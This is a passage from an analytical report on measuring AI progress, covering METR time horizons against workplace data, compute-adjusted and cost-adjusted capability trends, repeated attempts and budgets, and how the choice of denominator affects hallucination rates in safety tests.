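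These ratios compare the internal data with an extrapolation, not with METR's measurements. Naam converted scores on Epoch's capability index into time horizons, which gave the leading models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Dividing that figure by the ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

METR's own November figure was also about 27 hours, but at 50% success. With slopes between 0.6 and 0.9, a 50% horizon of 27 hours means an 80% horizon of about 3 to 6 hours. That is 13 to 29 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, far less than 133 times. Much of the largest gap therefore comes from the extrapolation, and some comes from comparing OpenAI's internal work with the best models from any company.

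The direction of Naam's claim is fairly certain. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original suite, and people disagree about how to interpret the difference. METR had already found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

Naam's post responds to three objections: the capability index might not be the ideal measure, Anthropic might be far ahead of the other two companies, and some workplace tasks might be impossible. The first objection has some merit. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, so a 10-point error would change a converted horizon fourfold. The second could explain part of the gap to the leading models, but not the 33-fold gap between matching models.

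Impossible tasks could matter more than either. Suppose nobody could complete 15% of employees' requests, perhaps because a file is missing or the request contradicts itself. To succeed on 80% of all requests, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones. For the model with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, that reduces the 80% horizon from 71 minutes to 7 minutes, while the 50% horizon falls only from 12 hours to 6.6 hours. If 20% of requests were impossible, no model would have an 80% horizon. The 15% is invented, so this example doesn't show that Naam is wrong, but it shows that an 80% horizon is a poor basis for comparing a clean benchmark with ordinary work.

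The choice of whose working time to measure could widen the gap further. If experienced employees need a quarter of the time a newcomer needs for the same work, a company that measures tasks by its own employees' time will report a quarter of the horizon METR would.

Naam's more important claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. A constant 33-fold gap would only delay the workplace trend by about 18 months at METR's current pace, whereas a growing gap would mean that benchmark progress isn't fully carrying over to the workplace. But four months is a short period, and METR's trend predicts only slightly more than one doubling in that time. Employees also tend to give better models harder work, which would hide some improvement in the internal figures. The evidence that the gap is currently large is stronger than the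 evidence that it is widening.

An employer deciding what to delegate should put more weight on workplace data like OpenAI's than on METR's chart. The chart is better for comparing models released years apart, because every model tested on a given suite gets the same tasks.

### From horizons to forecasts

If every horizon is wrong by the same factor k, and the doubling time is T, the forecast date moves by T × log₂ k. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 moves the date by about four months and a factor of 10 moves it by a year. The effect of an error in the doubling time, by contrast, grows with the length of the forecast. Over two years, a doubling time of 165 days multiplies the horizon by 21, and one of 131 days multiplies it by 48.

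Horizons on software tasks like METR's have grown roughly exponentially since 2023, doubling every three to five and a half months depending on the task suite and the start date. This is the most robust conclusion, and no reasonable change to the curve or the human times comes close to removing that growth. Large differences between models, such as GPT-4's few minutes versus Opus 4.5's five hours, are also robust.

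The number of hours for any one leading model is much less certain, and the 80% horizon is even less certain. Neighboring models on the chart may be in the wrong order.

Extending the line into the future requires a further assumption about its shape, which the past results don't determine. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four plausible trends to the suite 1.1 results and found that they matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

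## Adjusting capability for training compute

Whether a trend will continue depends on what has been driving it. AI models improve partly because developers use more computing power to train them and partly because developers find better methods, and either could slow without the other. The training compute of the largest models (the number of arithmetic operations used to train them) has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A per-compute measure is meant to estimate how much models would have improved without that growth.

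### Fixed score or fixed compute

An analyst can fix a score and track the compute needed to reach it, which falls as methods improve. Or the analyst can fix an amount of compute and track the score developers can reach with it, which rises. The two approaches can give different rates of progress. In this invented example, the scores come from a capability index, and this year's methods make better use of large training runs.

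| Training compute (operations) | 10²³ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with last year's methods | 90 | 100 | 110 | 120 |
| Score with this year's methods | 90 | 105 | 120 | 135 |

Last year's best model used 10²⁵ operations and scored 110. This year's methods reach 110 with about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. With the full 10²⁵ they reach 120, which would have taken last year's methods 10²⁶. Methods have therefore become 4.6 times as efficient if the developer uses them to save compute, or ten times as efficient if the developer uses them to raise the score. A university limited to 10²³ operations gets no improvement from the new methods.

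The two forms agree when the curves are parallel, meaning that new methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale. Analysts usually assume the curves are parallel.

### Effective compute

Parallel curves let analysts combine compute and methods in a single number:

effective compute = A × C.

Here C is training compute, and A is the number of operations a developer would have needed in a base year for each operation needed now. If the compute needed for a given score has fallen sixfold since the base year, a training run of 10²⁵ operations has an effective compute of 6 × 10²⁵.

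*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that hardware improves about 1.5-fold a year, investment in it grows 2.5-fold, and effective compute grows about tenfold. This leaves a factor of 2.7 for improvements in methods. A more recent estimate puts that factor at six, which would raise the total to about 22-fold a year. Over three years, tenfold annual growth multiplies effective compute by 1,000, while 22-fold growth multiplies it by about 11,000.

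Nobody can observe A directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual way of estimating it with the Solow residual, which economists calculate by subtracting what extra labor and capital explain from a country's growth and crediting the rest to technology. In AI, the same calculation credits methods with whatever raw compute doesn't explain. That includes gains from better training data, but also from practice on benchmark-like questions and from test answers that leaked into the training data. The calculation also credits compute with some gains that come from better engineering. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers have to work hard to keep chips busy as training runs spread across more of them. An outside analyst will see bigger models and no change in efficiency.

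The procedure is also circular. An analyst who chooses A to make effective compute match the rise in scores can't then use the growth in effective compute to explain that rise. Estimating A independently requires other evidence, such as a comparison of models trained with old and new methods.

### Estimates from published results

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho, used results from 231 models released between 2012 and 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Ho's paper found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. Developers tend to use their newest methods in their largest runs, so it is hard to separate the effects of better methods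 and more compute in such data.

Ho and colleagues tried to get around this in December 2025 by first measuring the effect of compute within families of models that share a training recipe. They fitted

capability = k ln C + b

to three families of Meta's LLaMA models, so k shows how much capability extra compute buys. With k fixed, b measures the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Their central estimate is e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold a year.

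The gain at fixed compute differs a good deal among the three families. The last column below shows each gain divided by 0.55 units, the total yearly rise of the leading models on the same scale.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly gain at fixed compute | Yearly fall in compute for a fixed score | Methods' share of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× | 55% |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× | 47% |
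| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× | 73% |

The compute savings differ by a factor of five, but the shares only range from about half to about three-quarters. Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, a modest error in it becomes a large error in the saving. "Methods account for roughly half of progress or somewhat more" is therefore a safer summary of these results than "sixfold a year". Even that share is uncertain, since the full range for the gain at fixed compute, about 0.1 to 0.5 units, would allow anything from a fifth to nine-tenths. The choice of models also affects the saving. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the best methods for their compute, rather than the most capable models, the central estimate rose from sixfold to ninefold a year.

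Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, give compute a much larger role. They related the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, to training compute, release period and developer. Between the first period, centered on early 2023, and the last, centered on late 2024, the efficiency of methods shared across the industry rose 7.5-fold, or about 3.5-fold a year. Each tenfold increase in compute added 0.79 to the log-odds of a correct answer, so this efficiency gain added 0.69. The compute used to train the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold, which added 2.9. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier.

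Their results look quite different at lower scores. The compute needed to score 15% (after a correction for guessing) fell 50-fold among major developers and almost 8,000-fold when small developers are included. The larger figure is a poor guide to typical progress because it depends on the one model that reached the score with the least compute. Even after adjusting for developer and release period, efficiency differs 41-fold between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Some small models were also trained on the outputs of larger ones, whose compute isn't counted.

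### Gains that depend on scale and reference

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran side-by-side experiments on small models. They trained Transformers (the design behind today's language models) with and without various later improvements, and compared them with LSTMs, the older type of network that Transformers replaced. Most individual improvements saved less than half the compute. Combined, the improvements reduced compute by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 that multiplying the separate gains would suggest.

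The switch from LSTMs to Transformers was different because its benefit grew with scale. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient at a fairly high level of prediction error and 29 times as efficient at a lower level. Gundlach and colleagues account for a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012 by extending the curves to the training budgets of 2023 and adding a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data. The 2024 paper's estimate for the same period was 22,000-fold. For a developer with only 10¹⁶ operations, the gain might be 20-fold, less than the roughly 32-fold improvement in hardware over a decade.

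These figures rely on a long extrapolation, from models with at most 29 million parameters to budgets about a million times larger than the smallest runs in the fit. LSTMs might also scale better if researchers tuned them as thoroughly as they have tuned Transformers. But the finding that gains depend on scale can hold even if the exact multiples are wrong, and it creates a problem for any measured rate of progress.

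Suppose prediction error, above some minimum, falls in proportion to C^(−α) with an old method and C^(−β) with a new one, where β is larger. The factor by which the new method saves compute is then proportional to

C^(β/α − 1).

This saving grows whenever compute grows, even if nobody invents anything. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, an exponent 35% larger makes the saving grow by about 63% a year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate this rate for a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, when LSTMs are the reference. When the reference is dense Transformers, which use the whole network, the saving is a constant factor of two, so its growth rate is zero.

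Davidson (2026) replies in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the distortion is small when the reference is recent. In Davidson's invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the second model with 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ operations, so the new methods appear 3.3 times as efficient. If the company instead holds compute at 10²⁵, matching the new methods' results with the old ones would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, a 2.5-fold gain. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, when compute has had little time to grow. That would make their internal figures more trustworthy than public estimates that go back to LSTMs, but outsiders would need the companies' data to check.

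It is also unclear whether progress in methods would stall if compute stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large training runs because they were planning large runs. With a fixed compute budget, they might look for methods that improve small runs.

### Anthropic's disclosure

Most leading developers keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate it. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years and that public estimates of Claude models' training compute have typically been too high. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

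Anthropic had corrected such a guess before, when it contacted a writer to explain that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶-operation model (Willison, 2025). In the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov lowered his estimate of 3 × 10²⁶ operations for the Opus 4 models after Kaplan's post. He also notes that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more.

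If analysts overestimate compute by a factor of m, the formula above makes b too low by k ln m. The trend in b doesn't change if m is the same for every model, but if m grows over time, analysts underestimate progress in methods. m probably has grown, because developers published more about their early models than about recent ones.

Suppose scores rise over two years as much as would be expected from a 100-fold increase in effective compute. Analysts who believe that compute grew 25-fold will attribute the remaining fourfold gain to better methods, which is twofold a year. If they overestimated the latest model's compute fourfold, compute grew only 6.25-fold, and the same rise in scores means that methods improved 16-fold, or fourfold a year.

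Such errors could explain part of the conflict between Kaplan's account and that of Mertens and colleagues. In the simple split above, compute contributed 2.9 log-odds units at the frontier (about 81%) and shared methods contributed 0.69 (about 19%). If the compute estimate for the latest top model was ten times too high, compute's share would fall to 59%. The two accounts also cover different periods, since the data of Mertens and colleagues end in March 2025. For recent Claude models, Kaplan's account deserves more weight because Anthropic knows the true figures. But calculating the rate of progress requires figures for individual models, not just a ceiling of 10²⁶ operations.

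### What to count as training compute

Suppose a developer uses 4 × 10²⁵ operations on pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text), 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, and 3 × 10²⁵ on generating synthetic training data with an older model. Experiments and abandoned runs take another 30 × 10²⁵. The model's training compute is then 4, 6, 9 or 39 × 10²⁵ operations, depending on what the analyst includes.

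If training compute counts only pretraining, any gains from later training look like the result of better methods. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found a similar pattern in open-weight reasoning models. Among models with equally good pretraining, scores on Epoch AI's index rose about half as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier. Some of that improvement came from better methods and some from compute spent on reinforcement learning, which a pretraining-only count leaves out. backslashN notes that Anthropic's 10²⁶ figure includes reinforcement learning.

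Comparisons of training recipes should usually count the compute used for the final run, including reinforcement learning, and for generating any synthetic data made for it. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models because a larger model's compute had contributed to their abilities. Estimates of the compute needed to advance the frontier should also include experiments. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and developers use a lot of it to discover the methods that reduce the compute needed for the final run. A developer who copies published methods can avoid most of the compute used for those experiments.

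Analysts should also apply the same definition of training compute to every model in the trend. If reinforcement learning grows from almost nothing to half of all training compute, leaving it out makes a doubling of compute look like a doubling of efficiency from better methods.

### When to use the raw trend

A forecaster who expects compute and methods to keep growing as before should extend the raw trend, because splitting it into those two parts adds errors and no information. The split is useful when growth in one of them is likely to change, for example because of a chip shortage. On Ho and colleagues' central estimate, freezing training compute would slow progress from 0.55 to about 0.30 units a year, or further if improvements in methods depend on scale.

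In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed how well 13 OpenAI models predicted code they hadn't seen in training. Prediction error fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. The curve alone isn't enough to tell how much of the acceleration came from larger training runs. Radar Digital adds that measures of the models' capabilities did not accelerate as much.

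Regulators care about what a model can do, however its developer achieved it, so they should rely on capability tests where they can. A regulator can apply a compute threshold before training starts, but the threshold goes out of date as methods improve. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. A capability that now takes 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁵ after about 25 months at the slow end of that range, or about 7 months at the fast end.

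Anthropic has changed its position on the compute threshold for this reason. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company accepted 10²⁶ operations as a starting point when it backed California's AI safety law, SB 53, but has recommended 10²⁵ since June. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider models' actual capabilities and how much AI is speeding up research.

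Using pretraining loss instead of compute would account for better pretraining methods but miss gains from reinforcement learning. Ivanov estimates that capping training compute would at most halve the speed of progress, if the open-weight results also hold for the leading closed models. Regulators who keep a compute threshold should lower it as fast as the most efficient developers reduce the compute needed for a given capability, since any one of them could train a dangerous model using less compute than the threshold.

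## Adjusting capability for running costs

Training a model is a one-time expense for its developer, but running it costs money every time. AI companies usually charge by the token, which is a fragment of a word. An analyst can report the price per token, the cost per attempt at a task, the cost per successful task, or the cost relative to paying a person.

| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
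| Price per million tokens | $10 | $1 | −90% |
| Tokens per attempt | 50,000 | 400,000 | 8 times as many |
| Cost per attempt | $0.50 | $0.40 | −20% |
| Success rate | 40% | 80% | twice as high |
| Cost per successful task | $1.25 | $0.50 | −60% |
| Share of a person's $50 fee | 2.5% | 1% | −60% |

The new model uses eight times as many tokens, perhaps because it reasons at length before answering, so an attempt costs only 20% less. It also succeeds twice as often, so the cost per success falls by 60% if the user can spot failures and retry them.

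Cost per success and cost as a share of the human fee move together only while the tasks stay the same. If the buyer moves on to jobs that cost $500 when a person does them, and the new model does them for $4 per success, the cost per success has more than tripled since the old model, even though the share of the human fee has fallen from 2.5% to 0.8%.

Price per token is useful for choosing between two companies that sell access to the same model. It is a poor measure of progress, because models differ so much in how many tokens they use.

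### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

In March 2025, Epoch AI tracked the lowest token price at which any model could match scores that well-known models had reached on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, fell 40-fold a year. Across all the benchmarks and scores, the price declines ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

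Both extremes come from short series. The 9-fold rate is for the price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on a programming test, measured over 18 months. The 900-fold rate is for matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA, and it rests on four models released within seven months. The price fell about 60-fold in that time, from $7.50 to $0.12 per million tokens, and a fitted line extends this to a 900-fold fall over a full year. For the GPT-4 figure, the fitted line gives a 40-fold yearly fall, but the first and last prices, $37.50 and $0.12, are 21 months apart and imply a 27-fold yearly fall. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were all recent and might not last.

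Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, found that prices fell more slowly, by about 5- to 10-fold a year, and they give three reasons for the difference. First, they multiplied token prices by the number of tokens each model used on the whole benchmark, so models that reason at length no longer looked cheap. Second, they covered April 2024 to November 2025, which leaves out the earliest years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. Third, they had almost ten times as many models per benchmark, which reduces the influence of any single unusually cheap model.

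Their main estimates use only models that no earlier model beat on both cost and score. For these, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA, 11.7-fold on a set of competition mathematics problems and 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark. The 90% confidence interval for SWE-bench Verified runs from 0.7 to 32, and a value below 1 would mean that costs rose. With all models included, the three rates are lower, at 3.8, 7.0 and 1.6.

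Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a company blog post from August 2026, puts the cost of a given level of capability at a thirtieth of what it was a year earlier.

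Estimates for the market as a whole are far lower. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) combined 21,024 list prices with a capability scale built from benchmark scores. Tracking each model's own price, as official statistics often do, gives a fall of about 7% a year, because companies rarely change the price of a model already on sale. Buyers mostly gain when a new, more capable model arrives at a similar price. To include that gain, Zhu estimated the change in list prices at a constant level of capability and found a fall of about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026.

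| Estimate | What it tracks | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Lowest token price for a fixed score | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at a fixed score | 5- to 10-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | Lowest cost per question for a fixed score | 13-fold |
| CatalystNeuro | Cost per task at a fixed capability level | 30-fold |
| Zhu | List price per token at constant capability, whole market | 1.7-fold |
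| Du | List price per token, economy models | 1.9-fold |

A 13-fold fall and a 1.7-fold fall can both be right, because buyers choose models differently. A buyer who switches to the cheapest adequate model every month gets something like the larger fall, while one who doesn't hunt for bargains gets something closer to the smaller one. Zhu's data could not establish any fall in the cost per completed task. They can't refute the 13-fold figure either, because they rely on token counts from a single date and cover only 14 of the 87 models that defined the lowest costs in the Epoch data.

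How long ago models first reached the chosen score explains more of the spread. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given score falls 66% a quarter (75-fold a year) when models first reach it, and 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later. One possible reason is that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. The most striking example in their summary is the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA, which fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. That is more than 80-fold a year, but the series starts when the score was still hard to reach. Gundlach and colleagues saw a similar pattern, with yearly falls of 31-fold for the highest band of GPQA scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. An analyst who always tracks recent records will therefore report much faster falls than one who keeps following GPT-4's level.

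Problems with the capability scale also affect estimates that adjust for capability. Zhu removed six benchmarks whose questions might have leaked into training data. The ranking of the models hardly changed (a correlation of 0.998), but the estimated yearly fall in log price shrank by 0.40 and 0.51 under two of the three methods.

### The best model gets more expensive

The cost of running the leading models on benchmarks has risen 3- to 18-fold a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues, even as the price of reaching any given score has fallen. The leading models are larger and reason for longer. A laboratory that always uses the strongest model therefore pays more each year, while a school that needs only a competent tutor pays less. If the cost of matching an old score falls tenfold in a year, and the best model costs five times as much to run as its predecessor, the best model costs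 50 times as much to run as one that matches last year's best.

Rising costs also inflate the trend in scores. Gundlach and colleagues estimated how fast the log-odds of a correct answer rose, with and without holding the cost of running the benchmark fixed. On GPQA, holding cost fixed lowered the rate from 1.30 to 0.68 a year, so about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending. The proportional reduction was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified (from 1.10 to 0.89) and on mathematics (from 2.6 to 2.2).

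These figures are for the models with the best combinations of cost and score. Among the seven models that set new records on GPQA, adjusting for cost made no difference. Seven models are too few to separate the effect of cost from that of time, since the two rise together, so this result is weak evidence either way.

### Agents' hourly costs

A longer task can cost more in total but less per hour of human work it replaces. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) proposes dividing the cost of a task at a model's 50% time horizon by the length of that horizon in human working time. If a model costs $20 to run on a task that takes a person two hours, its hourly cost is $10. If that hourly cost stayed the same as tasks got longer, AI would keep its price advantage over people.

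Ord read these costs off a METR chart showing how each model's horizon grows with the budget per task. Each model's hourly rate is lowest at a certain budget, and spending beyond that brings diminishing returns. The lowest rates ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. The models were much more expensive near the limits of what they could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of 1.5 hours. o3's cost per hour of successful work would be twice that, because attempts at its full horizon fail half the time.

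Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, which Ord considers moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If so, part of METR's trend would reflect spending that ordinary users can't afford. Ord cautions that METR had estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer reasoning models from those of the older o1, so the true costs could be several times lower.

A more serious problem is that the chart shows the maximum a model may spend on any task, and most tasks cost less. A model's horizon also depends on its successes on much longer tasks, so the budget has to be large enough for those, and dividing it by the shorter horizon overstates the hourly cost. GPT-5 needed a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon of one to two hours, but in METR's records of individual runs, its successes on tasks of that length had a median cost of about $1.29.

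Those records, priced at public rates, show no upward trend. Successful runs near each leading model's 50% horizon cost about 3% of a person's pay for the same work. When spending is capped at 1/32 of the human cost, horizons since 2024 still double roughly every three months. These figures are biased toward cheap tasks because they leave out failed runs, on which some reasoning models spend heavily. But they measure the work's cost more directly than Ord's method does and are better evidence on whether METR's trend depends on heavy spending.

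Anyone comparing AI with a person also has to include the cost of checking. Let a be the cost of an AI attempt, v the cost of checking it, p the chance that it succeeds and w the cost of having a person do the task. If a person takes over after every failure, the expected cost is

a + v + (1 − p)w.

Delegating saves money when the cost of an AI attempt (a) plus the cost of checking it (v) is less than the success rate (p) times the cost of human work (w). For a two-hour task at $120 an hour, with a $7 AI attempt, half an hour of checking and a 50% success rate, the expected cost is 7 + 60 + 120 = $187, compared with $240 without AI. If the attempt becomes ten times cheaper, the total falls by only 3%, to about $181. If the success rate rises to 80% instead, the total falls to $115. A reader of Roodman and Bye's summary similarly objected that retries, checks and human approval are part of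 the price of finished work and probably get cheaper much more slowly than 13-fold a year.

### Token budgets and repeated attempts

Most recent models score higher when they can use more tokens or try a problem several times. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A 30% success rate per attempt becomes 83% over five attempts, as long as the attempts are independent and there is a way to identify the right answer.

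OpenAI's preview of o3 in December 2024 is an extreme case. On ARC-AGI-1, it scored 76% with six attempts per puzzle and 88% with 1,024, which took 172 times as much computing. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the larger run cost about $3,000 per task, while another estimate is $4,500. A year later, GPT-5.2 achieved a similar score for about $12 per task, a 250-fold or 390-fold fall, depending on the estimate. The starting cost was so high because OpenAI had used 1,024 attempts per puzzle to gain the last 12 points, and much of the fall came from making fewer parallel attempts.

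Scores on ARC-AGI-2 also depend on spending. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's contest, reports that the top entry scored 24% at $0.20 per task. Outside the contest, ARC Prize verified Gemini 3 Pro at 31% for $0.81 per task. The same model scored 54% at about $31 per task when a program made it check and revise its answers repeatedly.

METR lets models work until their results stop improving, which is a good way to measure what a model can do regardless of cost. A trend in these results reflects both better models and higher spending, and it is often impossible to separate the two effects cleanly. Suppose two models score as follows at different budgets.

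| Budget per task | $0.10 | $1 | $10 | $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 35% | 45% | 50% | 51% |
| Newer model | 25% | 50% | 70% | 80% |

If a tester gave the older model $1 per task and the newer one $100, the published scores would rise from 45% to 80%. At $1 per task, the newer model is 5 points better, so the extra spending accounts for the other 30 points of the rise. At $100, the newer model is 29 points better, so the extra spending accounts for 6. Neither split is more correct, because the newer model's main advantage is that it makes better use of a large budget.

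### Comparing whole curves

A chart of score against cost avoids having to choose one budget. The analyst puts cost per task on a logarithmic horizontal axis and score on the vertical axis, then joins each model's results at different budgets with a line. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* does this for all three versions of its benchmark, connecting each model's results at different levels of reasoning effort.

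The vertical distance between two curves is the gain in score at a fixed cost, and the horizontal distance is the saving at a fixed score. In the table above, the cost of scoring 50% has fallen from $10 to $1, while the older model does not reach 70% at any of these prices. The older model scores higher at 10 cents a task, so the curves cross. Ord found a real example of this in a later METR chart, where o1 does better than o3 and GPT-5 at small token budgets.

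An analyst can track the whole market by drawing a curve, for each date, through the models that no other model beats on both cost and score. A buyer with a fixed budget can then see how much scores have improved at that budget, and a forecaster can see whether top scores have risen at the same cost or only at a higher one.

Charts that plot capability against running cost also depend on how they are constructed. ARC Prize shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, so records set by more expensive systems are missing. It marks unfinished tasks as wrong and bases some costs on the prices of other models. When a price is corrected, a model's position on the cost axis changes even though its efficiency has not.

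### Weighting tasks by their dollar value

Cost per success counts every success equally, although an employer may pay $50 for one task and thousands for another. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark OpenAI published in 2025, consists of 1,488 software jobs from the freelance site Upwork for which clients paid $1 million in total. It reports both the share of jobs a model completes and the money the model would have earned.

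On the public part of the test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed about 36% of the jobs but earned 42% of the money ($208,050 of $500,800). It did better on management tasks, which required choosing the best of several proposals, than on writing code. A correct choice earned the full fee for the underlying job, even though choosing a proposal is much less work than carrying it out. The dollar score therefore overstates how much of the paid work the model could have done.

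The share of jobs a model completes and the money it earns from them can show different trends. Suppose a benchmark has 90 jobs worth $100 each and 10 worth $2,000 each. One model completes 80 small jobs and no large ones, and its successor completes 82 small jobs and 4 large ones. The share of completed jobs rises from 80% to 86%, while earnings more than double, from $8,000 to $16,200.

Nearly all of that increase comes from four jobs, which makes the dollar score noisier. If job i has weight wᵢ, the effective number of jobs is approximately

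(Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²,

or 21 in this example. The dollar-weighted score is about as precise as an ordinary score on 21 jobs, not 100. It suits questions about how much paid work AI could take over, provided that the fees reflect the work the model does. The plain success rate is better for detecting small improvements.

### List prices and actual costs

All these price trends use list prices, which can differ from what customers pay and from what it costs to run the model. Zhu notes that large customers negotiate private discounts and that companies charge less for repeated text or for work that can wait. If such discounts have grown, the prices customers pay have fallen faster than list prices. List prices can also be ambiguous. On release, one model in Zhu's data had a discounted launch price from the developer, a different price recorded by an aggregator, and other prices from resellers.

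Companies can also sell below cost. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's summary suggested adding AI companies' losses to their prices, and expected this to make the curve much flatter. A constant subsidy wouldn't affect the trend, but if a company goes from charging twice its costs to charging half its costs, its price falls fourfold without any technical progress.

Open-weight models offer a partial check, because any company can host them and competition should keep prices near the cost of running them. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given GPQA score fell 4.6-fold a year among open models and 5.3-fold among all models. On mathematics, it fell 4.7-fold among open models and 11.7-fold among all models. If open models improved technically as fast as closed ones, shrinking profit margins could explain a little over a third of the overall fall on mathematics, measured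 on a logarithmic scale. After also removing the 30% yearly fall in hardware costs, the researchers attribute a roughly threefold annual saving to better methods.

General inflation is too small to matter next to a 13-fold fall, but it matters for slow trends. With 3% inflation, Zhu's 7% fall in the prices of models already on sale is about 10% in real terms. Comparisons with human pay should use wages from the same year as the AI prices.

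Models also disappear from the market. Gundlach and colleagues saw some prices rise because the cheapest hosts had stopped offering older models. They excluded those increases because they wanted to measure technical progress, but customers still have to pay the higher prices. If the last company selling a model at $0.10 withdraws it and the next cheapest equivalent costs $0.15, a chart of record-low prices will stay at $0.10 while the customer's bill rises by 50%. A price index for buyers should include only the models on sale on each date.

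## Choosing the denominator for failures in safety tests

Safety tests count failures, such as false statements, cheating or harmful replies. Some published failure rates divide that count by the total number of questions or attempts in the test. Others, called conditional rates, divide it only by the number of cases of a certain kind, such as questions the model didn't answer correctly. As models improve, that number can shrink faster than the number of failures, so a conditional rate can rise while failures become rarer.

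### Wrong answers and the hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, lets models decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong, partly right and declined responses.

| | Earlier model | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 80 |
| Wrong | 30 | 12 |
| Declined | 30 | 8 |
| Hallucination rate | 50% | 60% |
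| Wrong answers per question asked | 30% | 12% |
| Wrong answers per answer given | 43% | 13% |
| Net score (right minus wrong) | 10 | 68 |

The successor makes less than half as many false statements, but its hallucination rate is higher because the denominator has fallen from 60 questions to 20.

The successor may be no more inclined to guess than the earlier model, because the 20 questions it missed could be ones on which every model tends to guess. If the earlier model gave wrong answers to 14 of those 20 and declined the other 6, its rate of wrong answers on them was 70%, compared with the successor's 60%. Comparing the models only on questions that both missed would remove this distortion.

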